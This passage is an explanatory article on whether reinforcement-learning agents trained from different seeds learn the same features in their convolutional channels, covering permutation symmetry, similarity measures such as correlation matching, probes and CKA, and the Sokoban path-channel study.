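# Do different training seeds of the same game-playing agent learn the same features, and in what channels?

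## What a training seed changes, and why channel numbers carry no meaning

CoinRun is a platform video game that researchers use to train and study artificial agents. A program generates every level at random. The player runs to the right, dodges saws, lava and moving enemies, and earns its only reward for touching the coin at the end. The usual agent is a convolutional neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It plays many levels while an algorithm adjusts its weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. Training uses random numbers at several points, and a single integer, the training seed, determines them. A run is one complete training from one seed.

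Suppose two runs from different seeds produce agents that both finish 99 levels in 100. In the first agent, channel 7 of the third layer is active wherever a coin is on the screen and close to zero elsewhere. In the second agent, channel 7 may also respond to coins, or to saws, or to nothing a person could name. If it doesn't respond to coins, another channel may. If every run produces a coin detector, studying one agent teaches us something about CoinRun and how networks learn it. Otherwise, the finding may hold only for that seed.

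### From image to action

The agent receives each frame as a grid of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer passes a set of small filters over the grid. At each position a filter multiplies the nearby values by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. An activation function called ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. For filter j at position p:

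a_j(p) = ReLU( b_j + Σ_k Σ_u K_jk(u) · h_k(p+u) )

Here h_k is the k-th input channel, u runs over the filter's small window, and K_jk(u) is the weight that connects input channel k to output channel j. One filter's results at all positions form a channel, which is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs on the screen. A layer with 32 filters outputs 32 channels, and every filter in the next layer takes all 32 as input.

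A small CoinRun network might have five such layers, with 16 channels in the first and 32 in each of the others, followed by a few dense layers, in which every unit takes all of the previous layer's outputs. The network outputs ten numbers. Nine set the policy, which gives a probability for each of nine actions, and a program draws the next move from these probabilities. The tenth is the value estimate, a forecast of the discounted reward still to come, which in CoinRun is roughly the chance of reaching the coin. Researchers call this design actor-critic, where the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if its outcome was better than the critic's forecast. Nothing in this procedure favours one channel over another for representing coins.

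### What the seed decides

The seed determines the small random initial weights, the levels the generator produces, and the actions sampled from the policy's probabilities. A game agent's actions determine its next frames, whereas in ordinary image classification the network's answers don't affect the training pictures. An agent that happens to jump early gets frames from on top of a platform, and training on them changes its weights and therefore its later actions. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the cascading effect.

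Nagarajan and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness affects training on the Atari game Breakout, using a network that estimates a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With every source controlled, five runs gave identical learning curves. They then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs each. After 20 million steps, the standard deviation of the final scores was 44% of the mean when only the initial weights varied, and 17% when only the exploratory actions did. It was 12% when only rounding differences on the graphics processor, which no seed controls, were allowed. Each group had only five runs, and the difference between the effects of initial weights and exploration was not statistically significant. The experiment compared the trained agents only by score, so it doesn't show whether their channels differed.

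Agents with equal scores can also differ in what they have learned. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents on a simplified version of Maze, a game from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. The seed set both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the results cannot separate their effects. All the agents trained on mazes with a yellow line as the goal. When they were then tested with a green line and a yellow gem, most still moved efficiently, but many went to the line and others went to the gem. Yellow in a digital image is red plus green, and the researchers infer that some agents had learned to detect the goal through the green colour channel and others through the red.

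That comparison needed no special method, because the image format fixes which colour channel is red. Hidden layers have no such anchor.

### Reordering a layer

Take the first CoinRun agent and exchange channels 7 and 22 of its third layer, by hand:

1. Exchange the two filters, along with their biases. The coin map now comes out as channel 22.
2. Leave ReLU alone. It acts on each number separately, so it treats a map the same way wherever the map stands in the order.
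3. In every filter of the next layer, exchange the weights for input 7 with the weights for input 22.

The next layer now adds up the same products in a different order. Its output, the action probabilities and the value estimate stay the same for every frame, because k in the formula above only labels the terms of a sum.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, write the rule for any reordering. Let P be a permutation matrix, K₁ and b₁ the filters and biases of the layer, K₂ the filters of the next one, and σ the activation function. Then

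K₂Pᵀ ∗ σ(PK₁ ∗ h + Pb₁) = K₂PᵀP ∗ σ(K₁ ∗ h + b₁) = K₂ ∗ σ(K₁ ∗ h + b₁)

because σ(Pz) = Pσ(z) and PᵀP is the identity. Channels move as whole maps. Nobody can shuffle single positions inside a map this way, since one filter serves them all.

The scale of a channel's activation is also arbitrary, because multiplying a filter and its bias by ten and dividing the outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives this rule alongside the one for reordering channels.

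The symmetry holds during training as well as in finished networks. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) proves that if training starts from reordered weights, every gradient update is the reordered version of the original update. In a game, the reordered network also gives the same action probabilities, so with the same random draws it takes the same actions and receives the same frames, and the entire run is a renumbered copy of the first. Standard initialisation draws all the filters of a layer from the same distribution, so every renumbered copy is exactly as likely as the original. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early comparison of separately trained networks, gives these symmetries of architecture and initialisation as its reason for pairing up units before comparing them. Recent work such as *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) also aligns hidden units across seeds before comparing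 their weights.

The channels in a 32-channel layer can be ordered in 32! ways, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵. The five convolutional layers of the small CoinRun network together have 16! × (32!)⁴ possible orderings, or about 10¹⁵⁵. If two independent runs each have exactly one coin channel in a given 32-channel layer, the chance that the coin channel has the same number in both is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

Chance matches are still easy to find across a whole layer. Each of the 32 channels has a 1 in 32 chance of keeping its number under a random reordering, so on average one channel does. The average is also one for a layer of 16 or 512 channels. At least one channel keeps its number in about 63% of random reorderings, and four or more do in about 2%. Finding one channel with the same number and role in two agents is therefore not unusual, but finding a dozen would suggest that the agents had a common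 starting point.

### When two runs start from the same weights

The 1 in 32 figure assumes independent initial weights. If two runs share initial weights and differ only in levels and actions, channel 7 starts as the same random filter in both. That filter is already slightly closer to some patterns than to others, and training may build on that bias in both runs.

The evidence here comes from image classifiers. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks on small photographs, starting from identical weights and using the same data in the same order, but slightly changed the weights of one network in each pair early in training. Changing a single weight was enough to make the two networks diverge. When the researchers averaged the two final sets of weights in varying proportions, the loss rose in between, and the channel reorderings they found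 did not lower this barrier at all. In contrast, *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) reports that reordering cut the barrier between two networks with independent initial weights from around 70% added error to between 3% and 8%.

Reordering channels accounts for most of the barrier between independent runs but, as far as anyone has found, none of the barrier between runs with a common start. This suggests that runs with a common start largely keep their channel numbering, while their filters still come to compute different things. However, neither team checked what individual channels respond to, and both used search methods that can miss the best reordering, as Kwok and colleagues acknowledge. An agent's training frames would also diverge between runs, which may make the numbering even less consistent.

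### Layers that share one ordering

Some architectures tie the orderings of several layers together. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, y = h + F(h), channel by channel, so reordering h requires reordering the output of F in the same way. As Deng and colleagues show, only the channels inside the block can still be reordered independently, and a chain of such blocks has one ordering from end to end. The theorem on weight symmetries in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) likewise needs modification for networks with residual connections. The Maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek use IMPALA, a network of this type.

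Recurrent agents carry a state from one time step to the next, and a similar constraint follows from writing out the update. With image input x and state s,

s_t = σ(W x_t + U s_{t−1} + b)

Reordering a recurrent network's state by a permutation P turns the input weights W into PW, the bias b into Pb, and the recurrent weights U into PUPᵀ, because the state that leaves one step enters the next. The same ordering must therefore hold for the whole episode. In an LSTM, a common recurrent design, gates multiply the memory channel by channel, so they must also follow the memory's ordering. Some agents for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, use LSTMs. The shared ordering is still arbitrary, but comparing two such agents requires a single pairing of channels for all the layers that share the ordering, because separate pairings for each layer could contradict one another.

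### Why ask about single channels at all

In a network without activation functions, the division into channels would be as arbitrary as their numbering. Any invertible matrix R could replace the channels with weighted combinations of them, and the next layer could undo this with R⁻¹, so the network's output would stay the same.

With ReLU between two layers, rotating the channels in the first layer and undoing the rotation in the second generally changes the network's function. Suppose two channels have the values 1 and −1 before the activation. ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the values become 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so undoing the rotation in the next layer gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. More generally, ReLU puts a kink in the network's function wherever a channel crosses zero, and a rotation would move the kinks. Deng and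 colleagues prove that in feedforward networks, any sufficiently smooth rule for changing the weights that preserves the function at every possible setting of the weights is a reordering combined with positive rescaling, which excludes rotations.

The theorem makes the channel a real unit of the computation, but a concept doesn't have to occupy exactly one channel. The next layer can take any weighted sum of channels, so a training run may produce a coin signal that exists only as a sum. Particular networks can also be changed in ways the theorem doesn't cover, because it is about all weight settings at once. For example, if a channel is idle because its outgoing weights are zero, we can copy the coin filter into it and give each copy half of the original outgoing weight. The agent then plays exactly as before, but its coin signal is in two channels.

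A concept that has its own channel in one run can therefore meet several fates in the same layer of another:

- It is *relocated* if it again has a channel to itself under a different number, say 22 instead of 7. Reordering alone produces this outcome.
- It is *divided* if several channels carry it between them, for instance one that responds to coins against light backgrounds and another to coins against dark ones.
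- It is *mixed* if its channel also responds to something else, such as saws. A concept can be divided and mixed at once.
- It is *absent* if neither a channel nor a weighted combination of channels tracks it. An agent could get by without a coin detector if it went by the long wall that also stands at the end of CoinRun levels.

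## How the features of two training runs are compared

To tell these outcomes apart, researchers show both networks the same game frames, record every channel's activations and compute a score for how well the two records agree. The strictest scores are high only when a single channel in run B behaves like the coin channel in run A. Looser scores are also high when a weighted combination of run B's channels behaves like the coin channel, or when frames that produce similar activations in one layer also do so in the other. The same two runs can therefore agree perfectly by one score and poorly by another.

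A small invented example shows where the scores part. Suppose half of the test frames show a coin and half show a buzzsaw, independently of each other. Run A has a coin channel, c, and a buzzsaw channel, b. Each equals 1 when its object is on the screen and −1 when it isn't, so both have mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated. (A real ReLU channel never drops below zero, but subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation puts it on this scale.) Run B takes one of four forms:

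- Relocated: the two channels have swapped places.
- Mixed: the channels are (c+b)/√2 and (c−b)/√2.
- Divided: one channel responds to coins against light backgrounds, another to coins against dark ones, and a third to buzzsaws. Half of the coins have a light background.
- Absent: there is a buzzsaw channel, and a channel for something unrelated to coins or buzzsaws.

### Pairing channels one to one

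Matching starts from the correlation between channel i of run A and channel j of run B:

r_ij = E[(x_i − μ_i)(y_j − ν_j)] / (σ_i τ_j)

Here x_i is the activation of channel i in run A, with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, and y_j, ν_j and τ_j are the same quantities for channel j in run B. E is the average over all test frames and, in a convolutional layer, over all positions in the map. Dividing by the standard deviations removes the arbitrary scale of each channel. Comparing two layers of 32 channels gives 1,024 correlations, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation without trying all 32! orders.

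*Convergent Learning* applied this procedure to image classifiers but named a different algorithm, Hopcroft–Karp, for the pairing step. It also used a looser variant called semi-matching, which pairs each channel of the first network with its best match in the second, even if that match is already paired with another channel.

In the relocated case, both matched correlations are 1. In the mixed case, run A's coin channel correlates at 0.71 with both of run B's channels, while its buzzsaw channel correlates at 0.71 with one and −0.71 with the other, so the best pairing gives two correlations of 0.71. In the divided case, run A's coin channel correlates at 0.58 with each of run B's two coin channels, one of which is left unmatched. If the concept is absent, the correlation is zero.

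An equal mixture of k independent concepts correlates at 1/√k with each of them, so a three-way mixture also gives 0.58. A moderate correlation therefore shows that the concept did not reappear intact in a single channel, but not whether it was split across channels or mixed with other concepts.

*Convergent Learning* compared image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights and reached nearly equal accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For one pair of networks, the share of channels without a partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. This cut-off is lenient. An equal mixture of two concepts passes it and a mixture of four reaches exactly 0.5, so blending concepts in pairs can't explain the 92%. The researchers suggest that networks may use different numbers of channels for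 the same subject. If one has six channels for faces and the other has five, one face channel must be paired with an unrelated channel. Using correlation rather than another measure seems to matter little, since seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same when the researchers paired channels by mutual information, which also picks up non-linear relations.

Such comparisons are rarer for trained agents. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) applied the same method to several small networks that balance a pole, a much simpler task than CoinRun. Representations were more similar among the networks that balanced well than among those that balanced badly, even though the good networks took different actions.

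### Shifted maps and flipped signs

Two runs can mark the same coin in slightly different places on their maps. One run's filter may have the coin pattern in the centre of its window and the other's near the edge. The second map is then the first shifted by a cell, and the next layer can compensate by shifting its own weights. Because a coin covers only a few cells, a cell-by-cell comparison of two equally good coin channels can give a correlation near zero. Sliding one map over the other, for example by up to one cell horizontally and vertically, and keeping the highest of the nine correlations corrects for this.

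A channel can also be active everywhere except at coins. The next layer can use it just as well, with a negative weight, but its correlation with an ordinary coin channel is −1, so a search for the highest positive correlation will miss it. A search for the highest absolute correlation will find it. Flipping a channel's sign isn't a symmetry of a ReLU network, unlike reordering channels or rescaling them by a positive factor, so a negatively correlated match shows that two runs carry the same information but not that they learned the same filter.

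The pole-balancing networks use ELU, an activation function that lets some negative values through, and *Agent Embeddings* treats these values as important. The paper also gives an example of flipped signs in behaviour. An agent that pushes left, right, left, right and one that pushes right, left, right, left have strongly negatively correlated actions, but both may keep the pole up on average.

### Labelling channels by concept

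Matching needs no idea of what a channel detects. The alternative is to name the channels in each run separately and compare the names. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for image classifiers with a collection of photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, 1,197 concepts in all. For each channel they:

1. found the activation level T that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions;
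2. enlarged the channel's map to the size of the photograph and marked every point at or above T;
3. compared the marked region with the outlined region for each concept, dividing the area in both by the area in either.

The result, intersection over union, is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeded 0.04, and labeled it with its highest-scoring concept.

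In a game, the emulator or level generator stores the position of every coin, so nobody has to draw the outlines by hand. The fixed 0.5% threshold is a problem for rare objects. If coins cover 0.1% of all positions, even a channel that always peaks on coins marks five times the area they cover, and its score can't exceed 0.2. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, avoids the threshold. It is the chance that the channel is more active in a randomly chosen positive case than in a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect coin channel has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

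In the example, the best single channel for coins scores 1 in the relocated case and 0.88 in the mixed case, where the only failures are ties between a frame with just a coin and a frame with just a buzzsaw. Each half of the divided coin concept scores 0.75, so a researcher with a cut-off of 0.7 would label both halves as coin channels. Yet the two halves have a correlation of −0.33, because a coin against a light background is never also against a dark one. If run A had only the light half and run B only the dark half, both channels would get the same label, but the matching would fail.

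Labels would also mean little if random combinations of channels looked as meaningful as the channels themselves. Bau and colleagues tested this on one network, a scene classifier with 256 channels in its last convolutional layer. They replaced the channels with 256 weighted combinations of them, produced by a random rotation that preserves all distances between activation patterns. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less under partial rotations. The rotation discards no information, so the drop comes from the choice of axes. In this network, individual channels matched human concepts far more often than arbitrary directions did. The test did not compare training runs, so it does not show whether individual channels in a second run would match the same concepts.

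Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the evidence for single-channel concepts weak. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues display overlap with their concept by no more than 30%, and he sees no justification for the cut-off of 0.04. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of the concepts have a detector, while up to 37 channels count as detectors for "airplane". He proposes that a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it stops the network from being able to use the concept. In a follow-up experiment by the same group, removing channels reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

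The 37 airplane channels are a serious problem for comparing runs. Even if a second network lost a third of its airplane channels, many would remain, and a researcher looking for "an airplane channel" in both runs would always find one. A shared label is therefore weak evidence that a channel has returned. The small effect of removing channels is harder to interpret, because a network with 37 partly redundant detectors might lose several without much harm. Freiesleben expects, by extrapolation, that removing all 37 would also have little effect.

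### Probes and regression

A linear probe uses the whole layer at once. As Freiesleben describes it, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network, stores the layer's activations, and fits a logistic regression to separate examples with the concept from those without it. The fitted weights define a direction in the layer. In the example, a probe for coins reaches an AUC of 1 in the relocated, mixed and divided cases, because some weighted sum of channels recovers the coin signal in all three. In the absent case, the AUC is 0.5.

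The probe finds whatever separates the examples, which may not be the intended concept. In Freiesleben's example, a probe for basketballs may detect orange instead if basketballs are the only orange objects in its training pictures. Similarly, the coin in CoinRun sits beside the end wall, so a coin probe may succeed on both runs even if one of them has only learned to detect the wall.

Regression does away with labels and predicts the channels of one run from those of the other. If X holds run A's activations, with one row per frame and one column per channel, and Y holds run B's, the share of variance explained is

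R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

where B is any matrix of weights and both sets of activations have mean zero. The relocated and mixed cases both give 1 in either direction. The divided case gives 1 when run B predicts run A, because adding the light and dark coin channels restores the full coin signal. In the reverse direction it gives 0.56, since run A's coin channel can't tell the backgrounds apart. Anyone who reports only one direction may miss a division.

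Regression can also show how many channels a prediction needs. *Convergent Learning* added a penalty that pushes weights to zero unless they improve the prediction enough. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 channels from one network predicted a channel of the other with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, 2.5 channels gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372. Under the heaviest penalty, the errors were around 0.5. Many channels in these two layers therefore had a small group of counterparts in the other network even when they had no single partner. In the third to fifth layers, prediction was poor even without a penalty, with errors between 0.43 and 0.48, and the researchers could not tell whether the features were different or the fitting had failed.

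### Comparing whole layers

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, reduces two layers to a single number between 0 and 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts it among the most widely used measures. Its linear form is

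CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every channel of run A and every channel of run B (up to a constant that cancels). The same number results from comparing frames instead of channels. For each run, take the dot product of the activations for every pair of frames, which gives a table of how alike the network represents them, and then measure how well the two tables agree. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) uses a close relative, representational similarity analysis, to examine which game states different reinforcement learning algorithms represent alike.

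Rotating the channels of a layer changes none of the dot products between frames, so CKA can't distinguish the relocated case from the mixed one:

| Coin concept in run B | Best correlation with run A's coin channel | Best single-channel AUC | R² for run A's coin channel from run B | CKA of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| Divided | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.66 |
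| Absent | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

CKA tolerates rotation but not a change in how much each concept contributes to the layer's total variance, so it isn't simply a more forgiving regression. The divided case shows this, because two coin channels give coins more weight than one. If run B has the same two channels as run A, but with the coin channel scaled up tenfold, CKA also falls, to 0.71, even when the two networks play identically. Standardising each channel first removes the effect of scaling.

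CKA can also be high when one run lacks a concept that the other has learned. If two layers share 31 of 32 independent, equally active channels and differ only in the coin channel, their CKA is 0.97, so comparing how the runs represent coins requires a separate test for coins.

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to match corresponding layers across networks, and it does this well. They trained ten image classifiers from different initial weights and, for each layer of one network, picked the most similar layer of another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1% and 15% for several methods based on canonical correlation. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found a similar advantage for two copies of the language model BERT trained with different seeds. CKA rated layer 7 of one copy as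 more similar to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of the same copy, whereas a canonical correlation method did not.

A comparison can match a layer to its counterpart in another run even if most of their features differ. Kornblith and colleagues found that two of their classifiers agreed mostly in the directions with the largest variance. In a late layer with 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, one for each image class. In a game agent's last layers, the shared part might be whatever distinguishes its actions, and might include information about coins and saws only to the extent that they affect the next move.

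### What chance and untrained networks score

A search over many channels will find some correlation by chance, even if none of the channels is related to the feature being matched. With 100 independent frames and 32 channels unrelated to coins, each channel's correlation with the coin channel varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The largest of the 32 correlations averages about 0.21, or 0.24 if the sign is ignored, and one search in twenty gives 0.31 or more. Trying nine offsets for each channel raises the average to about 0.30 if the offsets behave independently. These figures shrink with the square root of the number of independent frames, but successive frames of a game are nearly identical. For anything that stays fixed within a level, such as the background, 10,000 frames from 100 levels may be little more informative than 100 independent ones.

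The other scores have their own chance levels:

- The best AUC among 32 unrelated channels averages about 0.64 with 50 coin frames and 50 frames without coins, if either direction counts.
- A regression on 32 unrelated channels explains about 32% of the coin channel's variance in the 100 frames used for the fit. Once a layer has as many numbers per frame as there are frames, the fit is perfect whatever the layer contains. A layer with 32 maps of 8 by 8 cells has 2,048 numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every score unaffected by invertible linear changes becomes useless at this point.
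- For CKA, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score when the frames of one run are shuffled so that each meets the wrong partner. It is √(d_A · d_B)/(m − 1), where m is the number of frames and d is the effective number of dimensions in a layer's activations. Two layers with 24 effective dimensions score 0.24 on 100 shuffled frames, and two layers with 80 score 0.81.

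For regression and probes, researchers can deal with this problem by testing on held-out frames. They fit the weights on some game levels and score them on others, because holding out single frames would leave near-copies in both sets. For the other scores, they can use shuffled data as a baseline. They should shuffle whole levels rather than single frames, which keeps similar neighbouring frames together, and must repeat every search over channels, offsets and signs used for the real score.

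Searching over layers needs the same care, but Shi and colleagues found that correcting for chance can itself mislead. They took the highest CKA over all pairs of layers between vision models and language models of increasing size. In one family of three language models, the score rose with size before the correction (rank correlation 0.68) but fell after it (−0.85), because the chance level grew faster than the score.

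Shuffling can't rule out agreement that comes from the input rather than from training. Random filters respond to edges and bright colours, so two untrained networks that receive the same frame will have some features in common. Trained networks are therefore also compared with untrained networks of the same design. In an illustration from *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (2020), two networks with different seeds learned to reproduce a sine curve. Before training, their CKA was relatively low only from the fourth layer onward, and after training it was high. Kornblith and colleagues likewise report that trained image classifiers resemble each other much more than they resemble untrained ones. The sine-curve result suggests that high agreement in an agent's first layers may be weak evidence of what it learned.

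### Whose gameplay supplies the frames

Every score above depends on whose play the test frames come from. If run A usually takes the high platforms, its recordings will contain few saws, so run B's saw channel will seem inactive. Run B may also have learned to respond to situations that run A never encounters.

The recordings also determine which objects occur together. Suppose run A plays so that the presence of coins and the presence of saws on the screen have a correlation of 0.8. The mixed channel (c+b)/√2 then correlates with the coin channel at 0.95, up from 0.71 on independent frames, and would pass almost any cut-off for a relocated feature. The problem is more extreme for the coin and the end wall, which ordinary levels hardly ever separate. Only levels altered to put the coin somewhere else can show which of the two a channel follows.

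A reasonable design is to pool equal numbers of frames from both runs, add frames from a third player or from altered levels, and report the scores for each source separately. Both networks must receive identical recordings. Recurrent agents need whole episodes replayed from the start, because their activations on a frame can depend on the frames that came before it.

Shared experience can confound the comparison, as it does in the ensemble experiments in the Q-learning paper. Several value networks were trained on separate batches and still became similar as measured by CKA, but all the batches came from one shared store of gameplay. Independent runs don't share gameplay, so this result can't show how similar they would be.

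### Agreement as a probability

Studies use so many different scores that their conclusions can appear to conflict even when they agree about the networks. In Shi and colleagues' framework for sorting this out, an alignment criterion specifies which relation among the test inputs to compare, how much difference to tolerate, and how to process the scores. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. For example, exact agreement on all distances between inputs implies agreement on their order from nearest to farthest, which in turn implies agreement on each input's nearest neighbours. The reverse doesn't hold, so two networks can agree on nearest neighbours but not on distances.

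Shi and colleagues ask how likely two independently trained runs are to meet a given criterion, which is more useful for comparing training seeds than asking whether two given networks are similar. In a simple model of reinforcement learning with three features, each run ends up in one of two states, depending on where it starts. If a fraction q of runs go to the first state, two runs agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This probability is 50% for q = 0.5 and 82% for q = 0.9, so a single pair of matching agents would not be surprising in either case.

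They also trained linear autoencoders, small networks that compress an input and reconstruct it using only weighted sums. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99 with any finite training set. With 4,096 or more examples, however, the runs reliably agreed on the space their features span, which is the kind of agreement regression detects. When weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was added, the runs also reliably met the CKA criterion. In this model, different runs learned the same space of features in different proportions, and whether CKA detected the shared space depended on weight decay. Their experiments on larger image networks contradicted several of their predictions, so the result may not carry over to game agents.

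All the criteria in this framework depend only on dot products between inputs. The relocated and mixed cases have identical dot products, so no criterion of this kind can separate them, however strict it is. A study of individual channels therefore needs a criterion from outside the framework, such as requiring a held-out matched correlation above 0.9 for every named concept. It can still estimate the probability in the same way.

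Showing that agreement between seeds is reliable takes many runs. In their training experiments, Shi and colleagues call agreement reliable only if the data support, with 95% confidence, a probability above 0.9 that two runs agree. The pairs they count have no run in common, so even if every pair agreed, this would take 29 pairs, or 58 complete trainings. The 100 Maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek would supply 50 such pairs, but that study compared the agents' behaviour, not their channels.

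## The view that the same concepts return in other channels

On one view, a game and a network architecture together favour one good solution, and almost every training run reaches it. Two agents trained from different seeds would then learn the same features and connect them in the same way, differing mainly in which channels hold which features. A researcher who has analysed one agent could expect to find the same features in the next, after some work to locate them.

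The idea comes from research on image classifiers. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that similar features, and similar connections between them, form in different networks and for different tasks. They called this universality and said it was speculative. The claim about seeds is narrower because it holds the game and the architecture fixed, so it could be right even if universality across architectures is wrong. The best support for the seed claim in a game agent comes from Sokoban, where one group described a single network in great detail and then looked for the same structure in four others.

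### A network that keeps its plan in channels

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and it helps to plan every box's route in advance. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent trained for two billion steps on levels with four boxes. The agent's input is a 10 by 10 pixel image, with one pixel for each square of the grid.

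The agent's architecture is DRC(3,3), short for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that uses convolutions, so its memory is a stack of maps instead of a list of numbers. The first 3 stands for three such layers. Each has 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one value per square. The second 3 means that the whole stack runs three times, in three "ticks", before every move. At each tick a layer updates its memory c and its output h, known as the hidden state:

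c ← f · c + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

The layer computes the four maps i, j, f and o, called gates, with 3 by 3 filters from the encoded image, the layer below and its own previous h. The agent solved 21% fewer levels when Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the old c with its average value, and none when they did the same to h. They therefore looked for the plan in the 96 channels of h.

The researchers inspected every channel by hand, and most had a readable meaning. For example, in a "box right" channel, a square is active if a box standing there will later move right. Twenty channels each track future box pushes in one direction, and ten do the same for the agent's steps. Another 29 combine two or more directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the remaining 37, eight hold the next action, eight mark targets (and in some cases boxes or the agent), and 21 have no clear meaning.

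Two experiments support the labels. In the first, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current image alone. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 others. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to group size. In the second, they wrote a different direction into the channels and checked whether the agent then made the corresponding move. It did in 86% of cases for the box channels and 53% for the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

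The labels only partly describe what the channels do. A regression on 17 features of the level and of future moves predicted the activations of the box channels with an average correlation of 0.66, and those of the agent channels with 0.51. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because simple yes-or-no features can't capture a plan that is still forming or a route the network has rejected. Some channels also have a secondary role. For example, one that mainly tracks the agent's distant moves to the right also responds to downward moves.

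### How the filters build a route

Because the plan sits in channels with known meanings, the researchers could read the weights between those channels as steps of a procedure:

1. Filters on the image activate a few squares next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other filters, the plan extension kernels, lengthen these fragments by one square at a time. A "box right" channel passes its activation one square to the right, starting from a box, and one square to the left, starting from a target. Weaker filters pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route tends to turn only where it can't go straight on.
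3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same extension kernels carry these values back along the route and erase the dead end, which leaves room for an alternative.
4. Where two routes compete for a square, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until the strongest is left. On a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active after the researchers deleted the filters between "box down" and "box right".

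This description allowed a prediction about larger levels. On long routes the activation faded before the two ends met, presumably because the network had trained only on small grids. The researchers multiplied the filters that update the hidden state by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. Before the change, it had failed on every zigzag level larger than 15 by 15.

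### Why one direction needs several channels

The network has six channels for boxes that will move down, five for left, six for right and three for up. Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons why this is useful.

One benefit of having channels for the same direction in several layers is that routes can grow faster. A 3 by 3 filter moves information by at most one square, so a route held in one channel of one layer could grow by only one square per tick. With channels in several layers, it can grow by one square at each of them. On a 20 by 20 grid, routes reached 7 to 10 squares from the boxes and targets within the first four steps.

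The other reason is timing. Suppose the agent must push one box right across a square now and push a second box down across the same square later. A single "down" channel would either conflict with the current push or lose the later one. The network has short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for pushes 10 to 50 steps ahead. The long-term "down" channel holds the second push while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the second push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

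So on this view, a concept can be spread across several channels. Each training run should produce a similar group of channels, with the same functions split among them in the same way. The first network has no single "box down" channel, so a researcher should not expect to find one in a second network.

### Five networks from five seeds

To test whether the same structure returns, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from its own seed. They used a program, rather than repeating the inspection by hand, to calculate how well each channel's activation on a square predicted that a box or the agent would later move from there in a given direction. A channel received a label if its AUC exceeded 0.95. It counted as long-term if it predicted moves 50 steps ahead better than the next move, and as short-term if it predicted the next move better.

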